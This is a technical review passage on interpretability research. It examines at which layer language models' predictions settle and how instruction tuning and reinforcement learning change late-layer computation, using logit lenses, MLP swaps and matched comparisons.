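If the second half of a deep model's layers only refines the prediction, the model may be using its depth poorly. Csordás and colleagues argue this from two further results. The models didn't do more of their computation in later layers when given harder mathematics problems or questions with more reasoning steps. And when the researchers trained linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper one, layers matched best with those at the same relative depth. The deeper model appeared to spread the same kind of work over more layers.

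Refinement in later layers can still determine whether an answer is right. Csordás and colleagues cite Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a network's layers had little effect on its MMLU score but made it worse at mathematics. In the tabular model, accuracy at layer 9 was already high for rows that clearly resembled their own class, and later layers added little. Rows close to examples of another class gained more from the later layers.

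Similarity between layers is also poor evidence that the later ones do nothing. A common measure is CKA, or centered kernel alignment, which compares the states of many inputs at two layers and equals 1 if one set is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, combine these scores into one number:

effective depth = L / ( 1 + 2 · sum over k from 1 to L−1 of (1 − k/L) · s(k) )

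Here s(k) is the average CKA between layers that are k apart. The effective depth would be 1 if all layers had the same geometry and L if their states were unrelated. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the measured effective depth was only 1.15 to 2.30.

This low effective depth mostly follows from the running sum. Gahtan and colleagues prove that even if the layers' additions were unrelated, the effective depth would be only 2L/(L+1), or 1.94 for 32 layers, because each state still contains everything added before it. Fifteen of their 16 models fell below this value, usually by 20 to 44%. They attribute the shortfall largely to layers making similar additions, and warn against reading it as unused depth. CKA also ignores rotation, which may be one of the main changes that late layers make.

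### Turning the state towards an answer

Haim and McNamee tested the role of direction with 144 prompts about the calendar, such as "Four months from March is". In one edit, they moved the state at the starting month or the interval towards that of another month or interval. This worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. In another, they moved the last position's state towards the average state for another predicted month, which worked mainly in the last third.

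A follow-up experiment tested direction and length separately. In the last third of the layers, giving the last position's state the average direction for another month, while keeping its original length, still shifted the prediction. Changing only its length did not shift the prediction at any layer.

The failure of the length edit is less informative than it looks. Haim and McNamee explain it with the formula softmax(W · h), in which a longer state makes the distribution sharper but doesn't change the order of the tokens. But all three models normalise the state before the unembedding, which removes its length, so rescaling the state after the last layer can't change even the confidence. Rescaling in earlier layers could matter, because it changes how large the existing state is relative to what later layers add. However, the edit only gave a state the average length for another month,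 which changed very little if those averages are similar.

A separate comparison on ordinary text is better evidence that direction matters. For pairs of positions with different tokens, Haim and McNamee compared the angle between the two states with the difference between the two predicted distributions. The two measures were unrelated in the early layers. In the later layers, states that pointed in similar directions tended to give similar predictions, while the plain distance between states remained a poor predictor. The relation between angle and prediction didn't appear consistently in shuffled text.

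Because normalisation fixes the length, late layers can adjust confidence simply by turning the state. For two tokens,

logit(Rome) − logit(Paris) = c · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the normalised state and the direction in the unembedding that separates the two tokens, and c is a constant for that pair. Suppose c is 34.4. At an angle of 85 degrees, "Rome" leads by 3, and its probability relative to "Paris" alone is 95.3%. If the late layers turn the state by another five degrees, to 80, the lead becomes 6 and the probability 99.8%. The top answer hasn't changed, but the chance of sampling "Paris" instead has fallen from about one in 21 to one in 400.

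### Correct counts that never reach the output

In some tasks, a model answers wrongly even though its middle layers contain information about the right answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Yet at most layers, linear probes could predict the correct count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy.

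For prompts that the models got wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. This difference grew most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads added about 9 percentage points and the final MLP another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the effect came from the final MLP, which added 7.5 points. They conclude that these components suppress the correct answer.

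This result doesn't show that late layers overturned a settled answer. Datta and colleagues selected prompts on which the final answer was wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end. They don't report that the correct count was ever the top token in the readout. The probe was also less accurate at the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information may never have reached that position.

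Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost regardless of the word. The same late push toward "1" would have helped on a prompt where 1 is the right answer. It is simpler to say that the last layers promote a default answer and the count has too little influence to prevent it.

### Forbidden words

Instructions not to use a word provide a stronger counterexample. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction to avoid that word. When given the instruction, the model's most probable answer avoided the word on 1,876 prompts and included it on 624. Violations were more common when the word was more likely without the instruction.

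In the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until layer 21 (again counting from 0). The outcomes separated only in layers 22 to 27. The probability kept rising to the end when the model disobeyed, but rose until about layer 25 and then fell when it obeyed. For prompts on which the word had been very likely, its final probability was 0.22 with the instruction and 0.93 without it. The average curves Rana reports don't show how often the forbidden word ranked first before its probability fell.

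Rana also measured what the last layer added directly to the forbidden word's logit on these prompts. When the model obeyed, the MLP added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2. When it disobeyed, the MLP added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8. Even in the obedient cases, the last layer raised the word's logit by about 8.5. Its probability could fall only because other words' logits rose more, so explaining the suppression also requires looking at those logits.

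The most informative result about commitment comes from an experiment on 250 prompts, in which Rana copied the last position's state from the run without the instruction into the run with it. Making this swap after the last layer necessarily restores the original prediction. So in the cases where the model followed the instruction, the swap raised the forbidden word's probability by the full difference between the two runs, which averaged 0.38.

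One layer earlier, the swap raised the probability by 0.24. After layer 25, with two layers left to run, it raised the probability by no more than 0.07. In its original context, the copied state would have led to the forbidden word. Here the instruction was elsewhere in the prompt, and the last two layers could remove more than four fifths of the effect because their attention still had access to the instruction.

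This is close to the earlier test of irreversibility, in which the state stays the same and the context changes. In these prompts, the state after layer 25, at 93% of the model's depth, didn't fix the output. That is far beyond the two thirds of depth at which Pena places commitment, though Pena used smaller models and different prompts, which might give different results. The averages don't show how many individual answers changed. The instruction "do not use this word" was chosen to oppose the answer, but a claim that no later layer can reverse a prediction must hold even in such contexts.

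Many predictions are therefore fixed in the readout sense, meaning that within one run the top answer stays first from some layer onward. The internal state, the confidence and the order of the other tokens can still change. A prediction is fixed in the causal sense only for the contexts used in the swap. Passing a threshold layer doesn't generally make a prediction irreversible, because late attention can still bring in information that favors a different answer.

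## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

The simplest way to check whether post-training changes when a prediction settles is to compare a base model with the instruction-tuned version made from it. Zhou did this in *The Convergence Gap* for six released pairs: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Across these pairs, the instruct versions stayed further from their own final predictions until later in the network. The measure is the convergence gap, averaged over tokens:

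gap(l) = average over tokens of KL( p(l) ‖ p(L) )

Zhou calls an instruct version delayed if its gap in the late layers is larger than the base version's. The delay is therefore measured in nats at a given depth and doesn't translate directly into a number of layers. Zhou also reports the layers at which the gap falls below certain thresholds, but treats them only as summaries of the curve.

Zhou found the delay with both the logit lens and tuned lenses. This suggests that post-training did more than rotate the middle layers' vectors into other coordinates, since a tuned lens fitted to the instruct version should have removed most of a delay caused by rotation alone.

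In the main comparison, each instruct version received its usual chat formatting and each base version received the plain prompt. Each model then generated its own continuation. The amounts of text differed a good deal. Mistral's base version, for example, produced 1.38 million tokens and its instruct version 0.50 million. So the models behind each pair of curves differed in prompt format, the text they processed and the confidence of their final predictions, as well as in their weights.

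### How confidence can look like delay

Post-trained models are usually much more confident than their base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration* using the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. It can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the branching factor was two to five times lower after post-training. At the start of an answer it could be ten times lower, at about 1.2 instead of 12.

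An earlier example showed that a more confident final prediction can increase the KL divergence of a layer that hasn't changed. The divergence can also increase when the model becomes more confident at every layer. Suppose that only two tokens matter, and that the leading token's logit is ahead by 1 at layer 25 of a base model and by 3 at the final layer. The KL divergence at layer 25 is then 0.27 nats. If post-training doubles every lead, to 2 and 6, the divergence rises to 0.35 nats, even though the top token settles at the same layer as before and layer 25 still has a third of the final lead. With a threshold of 0.3 nats, the base model has settled by layer 25 and the instruct version hasn't.

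Confidence does not necessarily have this effect under a top-1 rule. In Kim and colleagues' data, wrong, less confident answers tend weakly to settle later in both versions of Llama 3 8B, with an average correlation of 0.26 in the base model and 0.23 in the instruct version. If anything, a more confident model should therefore settle earlier by that rule. Two measures could show changes in opposite directions for the same pair of models.

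### Matching tokens on the final prediction

Zhou's first control is to compare only tokens at which both versions end up similarly sure. It works in four steps:

1. For every token, record the top probability in the final distribution, the entropy of that distribution, and the margin between its two leading tokens.
2. Sort the tokens into bins according to these three values.
3. Keep the bins that contain tokens from both versions, and weight them so that the two versions have nearly the same mix.
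4. Compare the gap in the late layers again.

Matching kept at least 80% of the tokens in every pair. Afterwards, the two versions' averages were close on all three properties, differing by at most 0.057 standard deviations. The delay remained, so differences in final confidence don't explain all of it.

But tokens predicted with equal confidence can still be very different. One might be the second half of a word in a news story generated by the base model, and the other the closing bracket of a list generated by the instruct version. The predictions for these two tokens may become fixed at different layers in any model. To remove this difference, both versions have to be run on the same text.

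### The same text in both versions

For four of the pairs, Zhou had the instruct version write one continuation per prompt, then fed those tokens to both versions. The instruct version processed them twice, with and without the chat formatting. Zhou then repeated the experiment with continuations written by the base version. The table gives the difference in late-layer gap between the instruct and base versions, in nats.

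| Text written by | Instruct version's prompt | All tokens | Matched tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct version | Chat format | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Instruct version | Plain | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Base version | Chat format | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Base version | Plain | 0.43 | 0.01 |

On text from the instruct version, matching confidence removed more than half of the delay, so greater confidence accounts for a large part of it. The chat format accounts for another large part, since adding it to the prompt increased the instruct version's gap by 0.63 nats with no change in the weights. With the same text, the same plain prompt and matched confidence, the delay due to the weights was 0.20 nats, about a sixth of the original 1.18.

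The matched delay disappeared on text from the base version. The 95% interval for the plain prompt is −0.04 to 0.06 nats, compared with 0.16 to 0.25 on the instruct version's text. Zhou treats this experiment as weak support because the unmatched differences have the same sign, and warns that the matching was less exact (up to 0.155 standard deviations). That caution is fair, but the experiment is still the most important qualification of the main result. It suggests that the instruct versions settle late on the kind of text they were trained to write, rather than in general.

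### Leaving out the final prediction

Matching on the final distribution makes the endpoints similar, but the gap still measures every layer against an endpoint. Zhou therefore also used measures that don't refer to one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between neighbouring layers shows how much the prediction is still moving:

movement(l) = JS( p(l) ‖ p(l+1) )

Another measure counts how often the top token still changes after a given layer. Doubling every logit wouldn't affect this count, so it is a cleaner test of the confidence explanation. The instruct versions were less settled in the late layers in these checks too, when both versions read the same text.

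Zhou, writing on GitHub as yifan1207, in *First-Divergence Factorial Diffing for Post-Trained Language Models*, also describes a direct comparison of the two versions at the same layer:

difference(l) = JS( p_base(l) ‖ p_instruct(l) )

Both models are given the same stored text, so the comparison of their intermediate predictions doesn't depend on what either would have written. It also doesn't depend on either model's final prediction. However, it can't show by itself that one version reaches its prediction at a later layer. If the two versions differ by 0.2 nats at layer 25, one may be behind the other, or they may be equally far along towards different predictions. The comparison is useful for checking interventions because it shows whether changing one version makes its intermediate predictions more like the other's.

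### Exchanging MLP layers

A delay in the readout doesn't show which part of the network causes it. Since both versions of a model have the same architecture, Zhou could run one of them with some of the other's MLPs:

1. Choose a text and feed it to both versions, so that neither can drift onto other tokens.
2. Run the base version, but use the instruct version's MLPs in a window of consecutive layers. Everything else, including attention, stays as it was.
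3. Measure how the gap in the last 20% of the layers changes.
4. Do the reverse, putting the base version's MLPs into the instruct version.

Zhou calls the first exchange a graft and the reverse a swap. Grafts test whether the instruct version's MLPs are enough to produce a delay, and swaps test whether the delay depends on them. The experiment excludes DeepSeek-V2-Lite because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. Exchanging a window in it is therefore not equivalent to exchanging one in the other models.

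The late window, which covers about the last 40% of the layers, had a larger effect in both directions than the early or middle window. The table gives the change in nats for each model. The training stages are as listed in the yifan1207 repository.

| Model | Post-training | Graft into base | Swap into instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Distillation, supervised, preference and rule-based stages | +0.61 | −0.82 |
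| Qwen3 4B | Supervised and reinforcement learning | +0.49 | −1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised and preference optimisation | +0.31 | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Not specified | +0.12 | −0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Supervised, preference optimisation, RLVR | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| Average | | +0.34 | −0.51 |

The effect has the same direction in all five models, but Gemma and Qwen account for about two thirds of the average. As a control, Zhou replaced the graft with a random disturbance of matched size in the same layers. The disturbance changed the gap by only 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real graft in the same test, so the late layers aren't simply sensitive to any interference.

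The measure gives the late window some built-in advantage. That window contains the last 20% of the layers, and new MLPs there also change the final prediction used to measure the gap. Earlier windows can affect the gap only through how later layers process the altered state. In the repository, yifan1207 describes the divergence from a model's own final prediction as useful context, but no longer as the main causal claim.

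Zhou then repeated the exchange with six overlapping windows, on 600 prompts and 128 tokens of fixed text per prompt:

| Window | Graft into base | Swap into instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width, before the late window | −0.001 | −0.384 |
| Whole late window | +0.070 | −0.625 |
| Late window, first half | +0.008 | −0.352 |
| Late window, middle half | +0.022 | −0.352 |
| Late window, last half | +0.050 | −0.443 |
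| Last quarter | +0.033 | −0.347 |

The whole late window again had the largest effect, but the graft's effect was only a fifth as large as before, and its interval (−0.048 to 0.189) includes zero. The evidence that late MLPs can create a delay in a base model is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they sustain one in an instruct version. The swaps also don't point to a boundary, since a half-width window just before the late layers reduced the gap slightly more than two of the three half-width windows within them did. Zhou concludes only that the late window is the strongest of those tested, and says the result should not be read as a sharp boundary or a complete account of the circuit.

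### Style without the answer

Zhou tested whether the late MLPs are a self-contained module for following instructions, in which case replacing them should remove that ability. Zhou chose Gemma in advance because its effect was clearest, and had the instruct version write freely with the base version's late MLPs in place of its own. Its average score for an assistant-like tone fell from 4.73 to 3.93 over 225 prompts, and the unmodified model won 95% of the direct comparisons. Correct formatting fell from 57% to 41% of 68 prompts. Accuracy hardly changed: the model answered two fewer of 60 MMLU questions correctly and solved three more of 40 reasoning problems.

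So the exchange affected Gemma's style of answering more than its knowledge, but much of the assistant's style remained. Grafts into base versions gave noisier results, and according to the yifan1207 repository, their output was much less polished than a real instruct version's. The repository also reports that, at the first token on which the versions disagree, exchanging middle layers more often changed which token ranked first, while exchanging late layers mostly changed the top token's margin.

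In a companion paper, *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested how much the late layers depend on the earlier ones. He combined roughly the first 60% of one version's layers with the remaining layers of the other, at the first token where the two versions disagreed. Across five pairs, replacing the base version's late layers with the instruct version's raised the instruct token's margin by 2.44 logits when the earlier layers came from the instruct version, but by only 0.76 when they came from the base version.

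The late layers lose about two thirds of their effect without the earlier computation they were trained with. The instruct token ranked first in 51% of cases with that computation and in 22% without it. When Zhou moved the dividing point between early and late layers, the late layers still depended on the earlier ones at every point from 40% of depth to the last layer, most strongly around the middle. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model commits to a prediction at some layer and post-training adds a separate correction after it.

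These figures come from tokens selected because the two versions disagree on them. The effect was about half as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The figures also measure which computation the late layers depend on, not the layer at which the prediction becomes fixed.

### A study that finds no general delay

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, compared nine base and instruct pairs on a narrower question, whether middle layers favour the wrong answer before later ones correct it. The test used 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one element that reverses the right answer, such as a negation. For two candidate answers, Deng computed

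contrast(l) = margin(l) in the first prompt − margin(l) in the second

where the margin is the first answer's logit minus the second's. Subtraction cancels any general preference for one of the two words. If the contrast at a middle layer has the opposite sign from the final contrast, that layer leans towards the wrong answer. Deng calls the largest such lean the wrong-dip.

To compare model families, Deng copied the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and measured which answer it produced there, rather than relying on the logit lens. The two methods can give very different results. For Llama, the dip was at 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with the copied state. This is a reason for caution about Zhou's readouts too, although a state may have a different effect in a neutral prompt than in the original one.

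In Qwen2.5, the instruct and base versions had about the same dip at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but from 3 billion up the instruct versions' dip was larger by 0.14 to 0.18. The dip grew by only 0.06 in Mistral 7B and shrank by 0.03 in Llama 3 8B. Deng counts the Llama result as a significant reversal, but the change is tiny, and with nine pairs tested, one result of that strength (p ≈ 0.02, uncorrected) could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that post-training made no practical difference to Llama's dip. All the models chose the right answer at least 97% of the time, so a test of their outputs would not reveal these differences.

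Deng's results therefore contradict the idea that instruction tuning always makes models rely more on late correction. They are compatible with Zhou's measurements, because a distribution can take longer to reach its final form without ever favouring the wrong answer.

A deeper dip in the logit lens midway through the network needn't mean that the prediction settles at a later layer. In Deng's data on Qwen2.5 1.5B, supervised LoRA fine-tuning deepened the dip from 0.49 to 0.65, but the last layer whose contrast disagreed with the output moved slightly earlier, from 48% to 46% of the network's depth.

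In a more forceful test, Deng used 150 steps of LoRA training to teach two models to reverse their preferred answers, which both then did every time. The point of last disagreement moved later in Qwen2.5 7B, from 52% to 64% of depth, but earlier in Llama 3 8B, from 44% to 41%. LoRA can therefore move a settling point, although it did not move the hard decision layer in seven of Aravindan and Kejriwal's eight tests.

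### Which stage of training is responsible

A released instruct version usually differs from its base by several kinds of training, as the table of MLP exchanges shows. If its prediction becomes fixed at a later layer than the base's, the cause could be supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, or the order of these stages. The stages also use different data, so even a clear difference between them might be due to the prompts rather than the objective.

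The pairs can still show that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for some of these effects. The repository lists only supervised and preference training for Llama 3.1 8B, yet that model's late MLPs have a larger effect than those of OLMo 2, which was trained with RLVR. Deng isolated supervised training more directly by fine-tuning base models only on correct outputs. This raised the dip measured with copied states from 0.13 to 0.36 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 0.23 to 0.38 in the 7B version, but lowered it from 0.05 to 0.02 in Llama 3 8B.

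A few developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, which helps narrow down where the change occurs. For OLMo 2, yifan1207 reports that the dependence of late layers on earlier ones changed most between the base model and the supervised checkpoint. In the Tulu series, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou found that the largest increase came with preference optimisation. Compared with the base model, the dependence was 0.46 logits after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after preference optimisation and 2.20 in the final model, which had also gone through RLVR. Zhou cautions that these increases can't simply be attributed to the stages, because each checkpoint was scored at the tokens where it first departs from the base model, and those tokens differ between checkpoints.

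*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through the same stages on a test of recalling information from the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 after preference optimisation and 48 after RLVR. A probe's accuracy at reading the information from internal states rose from 0.79 to 0.95 at the supervised stage and then levelled off. The small gain from RLVR may understate what reinforcement learning can do, because supervised fine-tuning came first and fixed most of the failures. RLVR might have fixed many of the same ones if applied directly to the base model.

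The training stage alone may be too coarse an explanation for a difference between checkpoints. Zhou trained pairs of models on identical answers with the same supervised objective, and varied only how the prompt requested the answer's format. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions, and the other received meaningless code words that it had to learn. Learning the codes increased the late layers' dependence on the earlier ones by 5.6 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, with the same sign in all six runs. If changing only the prompts can do this, a difference between a supervised checkpoint and a reinforcement-learning checkpoint can't be attributed to the objective unless both runs used the same prompts.

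Pena's claim that reinforcement learning leaves the commitment layer in place therefore can't be checked by comparing released base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Testing it requires training models from the same checkpoint, varying only whether reinforcement learning is used, and running them all on the same text.

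## Direct tests of whether reinforcement learning moves the layer

In a 2026 study of three model architectures and four reinforcement learning methods, posted on Zenodo, Pena reports that reinforcement learning does not move the commitment layer. Pena also reports that the internal states at that layer become steadily more compressed, the earlier layers remain unchanged, and the models become more decisive without becoming more accurate. In Pena's account, the early layers determine the output, a later layer fixes it, and training only strengthens that commitment.

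The abstract gives no effect sizes, describes no controls, and doesn't name the models or the four methods. It also omits the test that defines the commitment layer. The new study may use the same test as Pena's earlier swapping experiments in *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most*, which placed a causal threshold layer at 62 to 71% of depth.

### What "no movement" would have to mean

Some tests can't detect a change in confidence. Suppose a swap at layer 19 moves the margin between two answers from −6 to +1, so the answer flips. If training doubles every margin, the same swap moves it from −12 to +2, and the answer still flips at layer 19. A test based on flips therefore won't place the prediction at a later layer just because the model has become more confident. But it would also miss many changes in how the prediction develops before that layer.

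A claim that the threshold doesn't move also needs a stated precision. In a 26-layer model such as Gemma 2 2B, the band from 62 to 71% of depth is more than two layers wide. If the claim means that the threshold stays within such a band, a shift of one or two layers would go unnoticed.

The strength of the training also matters, because a short run could leave the layer in place if it changed the model little. The greater decisiveness suggests that Pena's runs had some effect, though its size is unknown.

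It is surprising that accuracy didn't improve, because RLVR usually raises accuracy on the tasks it trains, at least when the model gets one attempt. Decisiveness can rise without accuracy rising if, for example, a model's chance of answering correctly goes from 60% to 90% on one question and from 40% to 10% on another. But a reward for correct answers should raise both. Perhaps Pena tested different tasks from those used in training, or some of the four methods rewarded something other than correctness. They may have included preference optimisation, since some researchers count it as reinforcement learning and the abstract's opening sentence is about post-training in general.

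The compression could come from the text the models wrote. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, so if Pena recorded the states while each model wrote its own answers, the states could become less spread out even if the network processed any given text exactly as before. Compression measured on the same text before and after training would be stronger evidence that the network changed.

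### Reasoning models whose answers appear later

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models of the same architecture and size. The researchers split each model's written reasoning into steps, applied the logit lens to every second layer at the end of each step, and recorded the probability of the correct answer's token.

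This probability was generally near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle of the network and often rose sharply near the end. Li and colleagues report that the late rise was stronger in the DeepSeek model than in the Qwen model at 32 billion parameters. The difference was much smaller at 7 billion.

However, this comparison does not test reinforcement learning, because the DeepSeek models in it are distilled versions of R1 that had no reinforcement learning stage of their own. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, then made the distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen models on text that R1 generated. This fine-tuning could pass on behaviors that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning, but its objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the whole pipeline combines reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation.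 Qwen2.5-Instruct is also post-trained, so each pair compares two training recipes rather than one model before and after training.

The evidence for the late concentration at 32 billion parameters is also limited, because Li and colleagues give no matched figures for the pair. For the DeepSeek model, but not for Qwen2.5-32B, they report the ratio of the correct answer's probability at the last layer to its probability at the first. This ratio is about 65,600 on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 32,330 on the logic test PrOntoQA, but below 1 on MMLU-Pro.

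Such a ratio gives little information about where the probability rises, because it leaves out all the layers in between and depends heavily on a first-layer probability close to zero.

Even a plot of the correct answer's probability at every layer can make a steady change look late. In a hypothetical model, the correct answer's log-odds against all the wrong tokens combined rise by the same amount in every layer, from −12 to 2. Its probability still makes 79% of its rise in the last quarter of the network. If training doubles the log-odds at every layer, that share becomes 95%, and the ratio of last to first probability goes from about 143,000 to 26 billion. In both cases, the correct answer becomes more likely than all the wrong tokens combined at the same point, 86% of the way through the network.

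The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's final answer, so it doesn't identify the layer at which the prediction becomes fixed. And a late rise occurs without DeepSeek's training. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, more than 80% of the build-up came in the final 13% of the layers in 12 of 14 configurations.

### Removing the answer's direction

Li and colleagues also tested whether the answer's direction in the residual stream affects what the model writes. Let d be the correct answer token's vector in the unembedding, scaled to length 1. At one layer, they changed the state at the last position to

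h_new = h − α · (h · d) · d

With α = 1, this removes the part of the state that lies along d. They also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10, and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. Those higher strengths reverse the component along d and enlarge it. With α = 5, for example, it becomes −4 times its original value.

After the edit, the model wrote a new response of up to 256 tokens. The table shows how often its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. ProsQA is a planning test that requires finding a path through a graph. Each rate comes from 60 questions for the 7B models and 20 for the 32B models.

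| Model | Test | 50% of depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH-500 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 7B | MATH-500 | 12% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ProsQA | 8% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MATH-500 | 25% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeek 32B | MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ProsQA | 15% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
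| DeepSeek 32B | ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |

On a third test, of graduate-level science, no rate exceeded 10%. The 55% is the highest of 48 rates and represents 11 of 20 questions. Qwen2.5 32B changed on 6 of 20 at the same depth. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test).

The ablation doesn't show the answer moving to later layers. At 32 billion parameters, both models are most sensitive at 86% of depth on ProsQA and at 50% on MATH-500. At 7 billion, the DeepSeek model is most sensitive at 50% on both tests, which is earlier than Qwen on MATH-500. The 32B results look more like Pena's description, in which the location stays the same and the effect there is larger, although four depths are too few to detect a shift of a few layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the answer's direction has a causal role, but caution that the results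 don't establish a general rule about late layers.

Averaged over the three tests and four depths, the edit changed correctness in 19% of cases for the DeepSeek 32B model and 10% for Qwen2.5 32B. At 7 billion parameters the averages were 13.5% and 8%. (These averages come from the individual rates. The paper's text gives different ones, with smaller gaps.)

Correctness can change without the model switching to another answer. In one of the ProsQA examples that Li and colleagues print, with α = 5, the DeepSeek 32B model started normally and then repeated fragments of the answer word. With α = 10, another response consisted only of such fragments. The edit was meant to remove the word's direction, d, but if the original state pointed away from d, any strength above 1 pushes it towards d, which could explain the repetition.

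The DeepSeek 32B model normally answers 98.3% of the ProsQA questions correctly, so almost any serious damage to its output would count as a change. The 256-token limit may also inflate the rates, since reasoning models write long responses and may not reach an answer within it. Li and colleagues don't describe a control that edits a random direction or one that applies the token limit without an edit.

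### How both findings could hold

Even taken at face value, the two studies needn't conflict. Suppose that only tokens A and B compete, and that they start with equal logits. In a 28-layer model, A takes the lead for good at layer 16, leads by 0.5 logits at layer 20, and leads by 1 at the end. Now suppose training doubles the final lead to 2 logits without changing anything up to layer 20.

| | Before training | After training |
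|---|---|---|
| Settling layer of the top token | 16 | 16 |
| Probability of A at layer 20 | 62% | 62% |
| Final probability of A | 73% | 88% |
| KL divergence of layer 20 from the final layer, in nats | 0.028 | 0.219 |
| Share of A's rise above 50% that comes after layer 20 | 47% | 68% |

The divergence after training is

KL( p(20) ‖ p(28) ) = 0.6225 · ln(0.6225 / 0.8808) + 0.3775 · ln(0.3775 / 0.1192) = 0.219

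The top-1 rule gives the same layer before and after training, which is consistent with Pena's claim. But the divergence has grown almost eightfold, and more of the answer's probability now appears in the late layers, which fits the pattern Li and colleagues describe. A swap test would probably also give the same threshold if the last layers increase the lead of whichever token is already ahead.

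Zhou designed endpoint matching to remove this effect. In this example, it would compare the trained model's prediction with one from the original model that also ends near 88%. After matching, 0.43 nats remained with the logit lens and 0.76 with tuned lenses, so sharpening doesn't explain every reported delay.

Matching can also leave part of the difference in this example, depending on how the original model reaches its more confident predictions. Suppose its predictions with a final lead of 2 typically have a lead of 1 at layer 20. Their divergence at that layer is then 0.08 nats, compared with 0.22 in the trained model. The remaining 0.14 nats is a real difference, because the trained model builds more of the same final lead after layer 20. The top token could still settle at layer 16 in both models, so a delay can remain after endpoint matching even if the settling layer hasn't moved.

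But the top token also changed an average of 0.20 more times per token in the remaining layers of Zhou's instruct versions. If reinforcement learning had the same effect, Pena's claim would be wrong, at least for settling layers.

### The same readout on successive checkpoints

Checkpoints from successive training stages allow a closer comparison. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used Tulu 3's checkpoints to track unintended behaviours that the models had learned from the supervised data. Some grew stronger in the later stages and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but they generally didn't disappear. A shift in the settling layer that begins in supervised fine-tuning might also persist through RLVR.

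*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* comes close to a direct test. It follows Olmo 3 7B through checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning on code, and also covers the training stages of OLMo 2 7B. However, its probes measure whether an internal state contains a fact from the prompt, not the layer at which a prediction settles. The paper also distinguishes frozen probes, which are fitted once and applied unchanged to every checkpoint, from refitted probes, which are fitted anew at each checkpoint. This distinction matters for any readout, and the accuracies of the two kinds of probe changed differently during post-training.

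If a frozen probe gets worse after training and a refitted one doesn't, training has probably changed how the model represents the information without removing it. Similarly, a tuned lens fitted to the supervised checkpoint might make the RLVR checkpoint's prediction seem to settle at a later layer only because training has slightly changed how its states are represented. A shift is more convincing if it appears with both the frozen lens and one refitted to the RLVR checkpoint.

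The paper also excludes an older plot because each checkpoint's best layer was chosen by accuracy on the test data. Choosing it this way could easily make the layer appear to move. If layers 17 to 22 all score about the same, noise determines which scores highest, and the "best" layer can jump by five between checkpoints while the accuracy curve hardly changes.

Applying the same lens to the Tulu 3 checkpoints before and after RLVR, on the same text, would show the overall effect of that stage. It wouldn't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the stage's prompts, the answers the model generated or the additional training.

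### An experiment that isolates reinforcement learning

A better experiment would start several runs from one checkpoint and vary only the training signal:

1. The first run uses GRPO with an automatic check of the answers.
2. The second uses supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers that the first run sampled, in the same order and with the same number of updates.
3. The third repeats the first run's procedure, but shuffles the rewards among the answers in each group, so that they carry no information about correctness.

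All three runs should update the same weights, use the same prompts and be repeated with several random seeds. The supervised run shows how much of an effect comes from training on this kind of text. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, which the supervised run can't fully reproduce, but that is part of what reinforcement learning does. The shuffled run shows how far the layer drifts under similar updates without a useful signal.

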